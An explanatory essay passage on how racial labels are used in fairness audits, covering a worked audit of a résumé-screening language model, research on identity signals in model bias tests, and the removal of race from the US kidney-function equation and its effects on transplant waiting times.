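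The people a system affects may notice problems that its designers miss. Bogen advises organizations to build lasting relationships with these people and involve them in designing the data collection and deciding what counts as fair. Job applicants might point out that a form has no box for them, or say they would rather give their race after a hiring decision than before it. They may also disagree with one another, as parents and civil rights groups did about a "multiracial" box on the census. Consulting them does not settle whose view should prevail, and it achieves little if the employer has already bought the software.

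### An audit of a hiring model

Suppose an employer wants a language model to read résumés and pass about 30% of them to human interviewers. An auditor first asks how the model learned to score people. If it imitates managers whose past decisions led to discrimination settlements, she can recommend against using it without further checks. If it passes this check, she lists the harms she suspects and chooses a label that fits each one.

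| Suspected harm | Label | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The model responds to names | The race that readers infer from each name | A panel that sees only the names |
| The model responds to photographs | The race and skin tone that viewers perceive | Several viewers for each photograph |
| Good applicants from some groups lose interviews and later opportunities | The applicants' own answers, and the race they think others see | Applicants, on a voluntary form |

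The auditor gives the model each of 1,000 résumés twice, once with a white-sounding name and once with a Black-sounding one. The two sets of names should suggest similar ages and social classes. Otherwise, she could mistake a response to age or social class for a response to race.

| | Passes with Black-sounding name | Fails with Black-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with white-sounding name | 250 | 50 |
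| Fails with white-sounding name | 20 | 680 |

The model passes 30% of résumés with white-sounding names and 27% of the same résumés with Black-sounding names. The 95% confidence interval for the 3-point gap runs from about 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. This result would justify hiding names from the model and repeating the test with other clues to race. It would not show that the pass rate for real Black applicants is 3 points lower, since many have names that few readers would associate with any race. If the test found no gap, that result would apply only to these names and jobs.

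An auditor testing how a hiring model uses photographs can compare its scores for pairs of faces that differ in perceived race but have similar lighting, age and expression. She should keep every viewer's judgment of each face's race, because disagreement shows which faces are hard to classify. Applicants' own racial identities are less relevant here, since the model has only the image. A gap in scores would justify removing the photographs, but the employer could remove them anyway, as few jobs depend on appearance.

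To learn whether a hiring model rejects qualified applicants from some groups more often, the auditor needs real applicants. The employer never learns how most rejected applicants would have done, so the auditor draws a random sample that includes them. Interviewers who do not know the model's scores judge who is qualified. Suppose the model had passed 44 of 80 qualified Black applicants (55%) and 78 of 120 qualified white applicants (65%).

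The gap is 10 points, but its confidence interval runs from about −4 to 24, so the auditor cannot tell whether the model treats the groups differently. If she sampled four times as many people and found the same rates, the interval would be about 3 to 17. That result would justify suspending the model while she looked for the cause, although the interviewers may have biases of their own. It would not show that the model responds to race. She might find, for example, that it favors people recommended by current employees, and that most of those employees are white. The employer could then stop counting recommendations for everyone.

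The second question on the form, about how others see the applicant, can help locate the problem. If Hispanic applicants who think others see them as white do as well as white applicants, while other Hispanic applicants do worse, earlier employers or teachers may have treated the two Hispanic groups differently, in ways that affected their résumés. To study careers directly, the auditor would have to follow both hired and rejected applicants for years and compare their pay and promotions.

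She should record the model version, the names and the panel's answers, the wording of the form, how many applicants left it blank, and every comparison she made. It would also help to agree with the employer beforehand on what to do about gaps of different sizes. Otherwise the employer can decide after seeing the results that the gap is too small to matter.

### How tests of language models represent identity

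The name test in this audit measures what Bogen calls representations. The people on the résumés are invented, so the auditor can run the test before any real applicant uses the system and without collecting anyone's race. Researchers who test language models signal identity in four main ways.

| Signal | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stated group | A prompt that describes an applicant as a Black woman | Response to the category itself |
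| Name | A résumé from "Jamal" | Response to whatever the model infers from the name |
| Dialect | The same message in African American English | Response to a way of speaking that many Black Americans do not use |
| Persona | An instruction to answer as a Black woman would | How the model portrays the group |

These signals can give conflicting results. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models matching texts in African American English and standard American English. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs and more often suggested convicting them of crimes. When a prompt explicitly mentioned Black people, the newer of these models described them fairly favorably. These models are now old, but a test that only states people's race could still miss this kind of prejudice.

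In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that prompts that had removed bias in simple hiring tests often failed when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favor of Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The models could also infer race from the college an applicant had attended, so hiding names would not be enough to conceal it.

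Personas are a poor source of information about real groups. Angelina Wang and two co-authors (2025) compared models' answers with those of 3,200 people. When models answered as members of a group, their answers were often closer to outsiders' impressions of the group than to what its members said, and they varied less. Giving the model a name common in the group, instead of stating the group, helped somewhat.

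Most of these tests treat any difference between groups as a fault, but sometimes the same answer for everyone is wrong. In the United States, for example, only men must register for a possible military draft. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang et al., 2025) uses about 16,000 questions to test whether models distinguish between groups when they should and only then. Some models that had scored almost perfectly on older fairness tests scored no more than 75% on this one. The researchers had to decide which differences are appropriate, and people will dispute some of those decisions.

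*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) gives models separate scores for fairness and for knowledge of the facts. It tests six language models and four image generators, using official statistics on subjects such as unemployment, poverty and obesity. Its racial categories are Asian, Black, Hispanic and white. The test counts Pacific Islanders as Asian and omits multiracial people, so a model could get a perfect score and still be badly wrong about both groups.

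### Removing race from the kidney-function equation

Kidney testing in the United States shows, on a large scale, what happens when institutions stop using a racial label as an input. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Laboratories usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood.

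In 1999 researchers added race to a standard equation for estimating glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of kidney function, because some studies had found higher creatinine in Black people than in others with the same GFR. Some of these studies included few Black patients, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), and the change also drew on a false theory about why creatinine levels differ. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* reports that the adjustment raised Black patients' estimates by 21.2% in this equation and 15.9% in its 2009 successor.

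In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended a new equation without race. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* writes it as

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

Scr is creatinine in milligrams per deciliter. For women κ is 0.7 and α is −0.241, and for men κ is 0.9 and α is −0.302. The equation therefore still depends on a label for sex.

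A 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.8 would get these estimates:

| | If his record says Black | If it says anything else |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 20.2 | 17.4 |
| 2021 equation | 18.5 | 18.5 |

According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, patients in the United States can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls to about 20. Under the old equation, this man could start if a clerk had recorded him as white but not if the clerk had recorded him as Black.

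The task force considered 26 approaches before narrowing them to five (American Society of Nephrology, 2021). Two of its members were patients (National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN form joint task force*). *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* explains that the task force chose an equation that laboratories could adopt immediately, that was developed with data from diverse people, and whose possible harms would not fall mainly on one group. In *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in clinical practice*, Brazilian medical societies add the practical objection that the old race adjustment offered no good way to handle patients who were multiracial, declined to state their race, or had been misclassified by a clinic.

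### Effects on diagnosis

Critics of the change to a race-neutral eGFR calculation worried about accuracy. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, some people saw the change as an unscientific concession to activists, while others thought that sorting patients into Black and non-Black lacked scientific merit.

The evidence partly supports both sides. Physician's Weekly (2021) reported that the 2009 equation overestimated GFR by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The 2021 equation underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. Removing race therefore widened the gap between the groups' errors from about 3 units to 7.5. Because the new equation tends to underestimate GFR in Black patients, doctors are now more likely to catch their kidney disease early. But an estimate that is too low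 can also lead doctors to withhold a useful drug or prescribe too little of it.

The new equation raised the estimated share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease, while the share among others stayed similar or fell (*New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR without race* (2021)). Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose the diagnosis. Some of them probably do have the disease, since the new equation tends to overestimate kidney function in non-Black patients. Williams argues that the old equation led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR.

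Simply deleting the adjustment from the old equation would have been worse. In *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, which combines several studies, that version produced the largest underestimate for Black participants, 12.3 units. Yet according to *CYSTATIN C*, the European federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 equation without the values for Black people, on the grounds that fewer Black people live in Europe.

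The best results came from adding a second blood test, which measures the protein cystatin C. Equations that use both creatinine and cystatin C, without race, were more accurate than those that use either substance alone, and they had smaller differences between Black and non-Black participants. Race had partly compensated for the limits of the creatinine test, and cystatin C does so better. The task force recommended using cystatin C more widely.

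### Effects on transplant waiting

American transplant programs have had to use race-free estimates since July 2022. In January 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, also ordered hospitals to find Black patients who would have qualified earlier without the race adjustment and to credit them with the lost time.

By June 2025, 21,119 patients had been credited with a median of 1.7 extra years of waiting time, and 51,061 years in total (HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants*). Of these patients, 7,484 received a kidney during the study. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings soon after the policy began and then leveled off, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide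 intervention* reports increases for patients who joined the list before starting dialysis and for those who joined after. Because the study compared rates before and after the policy, other changes in transplant care may explain part of the rise.

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Some had no old test results because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some hospitals may also have lacked the staff to search for records that could be years old and held by another health system.

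Hospitals needed racial labels to repair the harm caused by an earlier use of a racial label. According to The Alliance, candidates with several recorded races could qualify if one of them was Black. But whether someone had lost time depended on the label a laboratory had used years earlier. A woman who identifies as Black but whom the laboratory had listed as white lost no time to the adjustment. A record of who assigned each label, and when, would have made such cases much easier to sort out.

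The label is still needed to check the results. OPTN (2024) planned to track Black candidates' waiting times, deaths on the list and chances of a transplant. The study's researchers warn that recent efforts to stop collecting race in the national kidney disease database would make such checks harder, the journalist Nancy Lapid reported. Elsewhere in medicine, a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

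### What better labels cost, and whether they change decisions

An employer that adopts these reforms will have to collect and protect more data. Many applicants will leave a voluntary form blank, and those who answer may differ from those who do not. Extra questions about detailed ancestry or how others see them will probably lead to more blanks. Bogen suggests limiting the privacy risk with safeguards like LinkedIn's, including the deletion of individual answers after the audit. But nobody can recheck the audit once the answers are deleted, so the employer has to choose how long to keep them.

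More detailed labels also mean smaller groups. Wang argues that auditors can manage this problem by choosing groups to suit their purpose instead of testing every combination. One badly treated group is enough to show that a supposedly fair model discriminates. An auditor checking whether a model is legal can concentrate on the groups the law protects.

The risk of a lawsuit may be the biggest deterrent, since an employer that records a gap may be sued whether it ignores the gap or corrects it by race. Keeping no records does not fully protect an organization either. The nonprofit that managed the transplant network faces a proposed class action over the kidney adjustment and argues that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated kidney function (Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*).

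Mickel acknowledges that her form would do less good if people treated it as one more checklist. An employer could fill in all 25 answers honestly and keep using the same model. The kidney reforms achieved more because the transplant network could give hospitals orders. It set a deadline of January 3, 2024 for hospitals to review their waiting lists (OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race inclusive eGFR calculations*), and in 2025 it strengthened the continuing requirements (OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025)). No comparable body oversees most hiring models. An employer could partly bind itself by publishing, before the audit, how large a gap would lead it to stop using the model.
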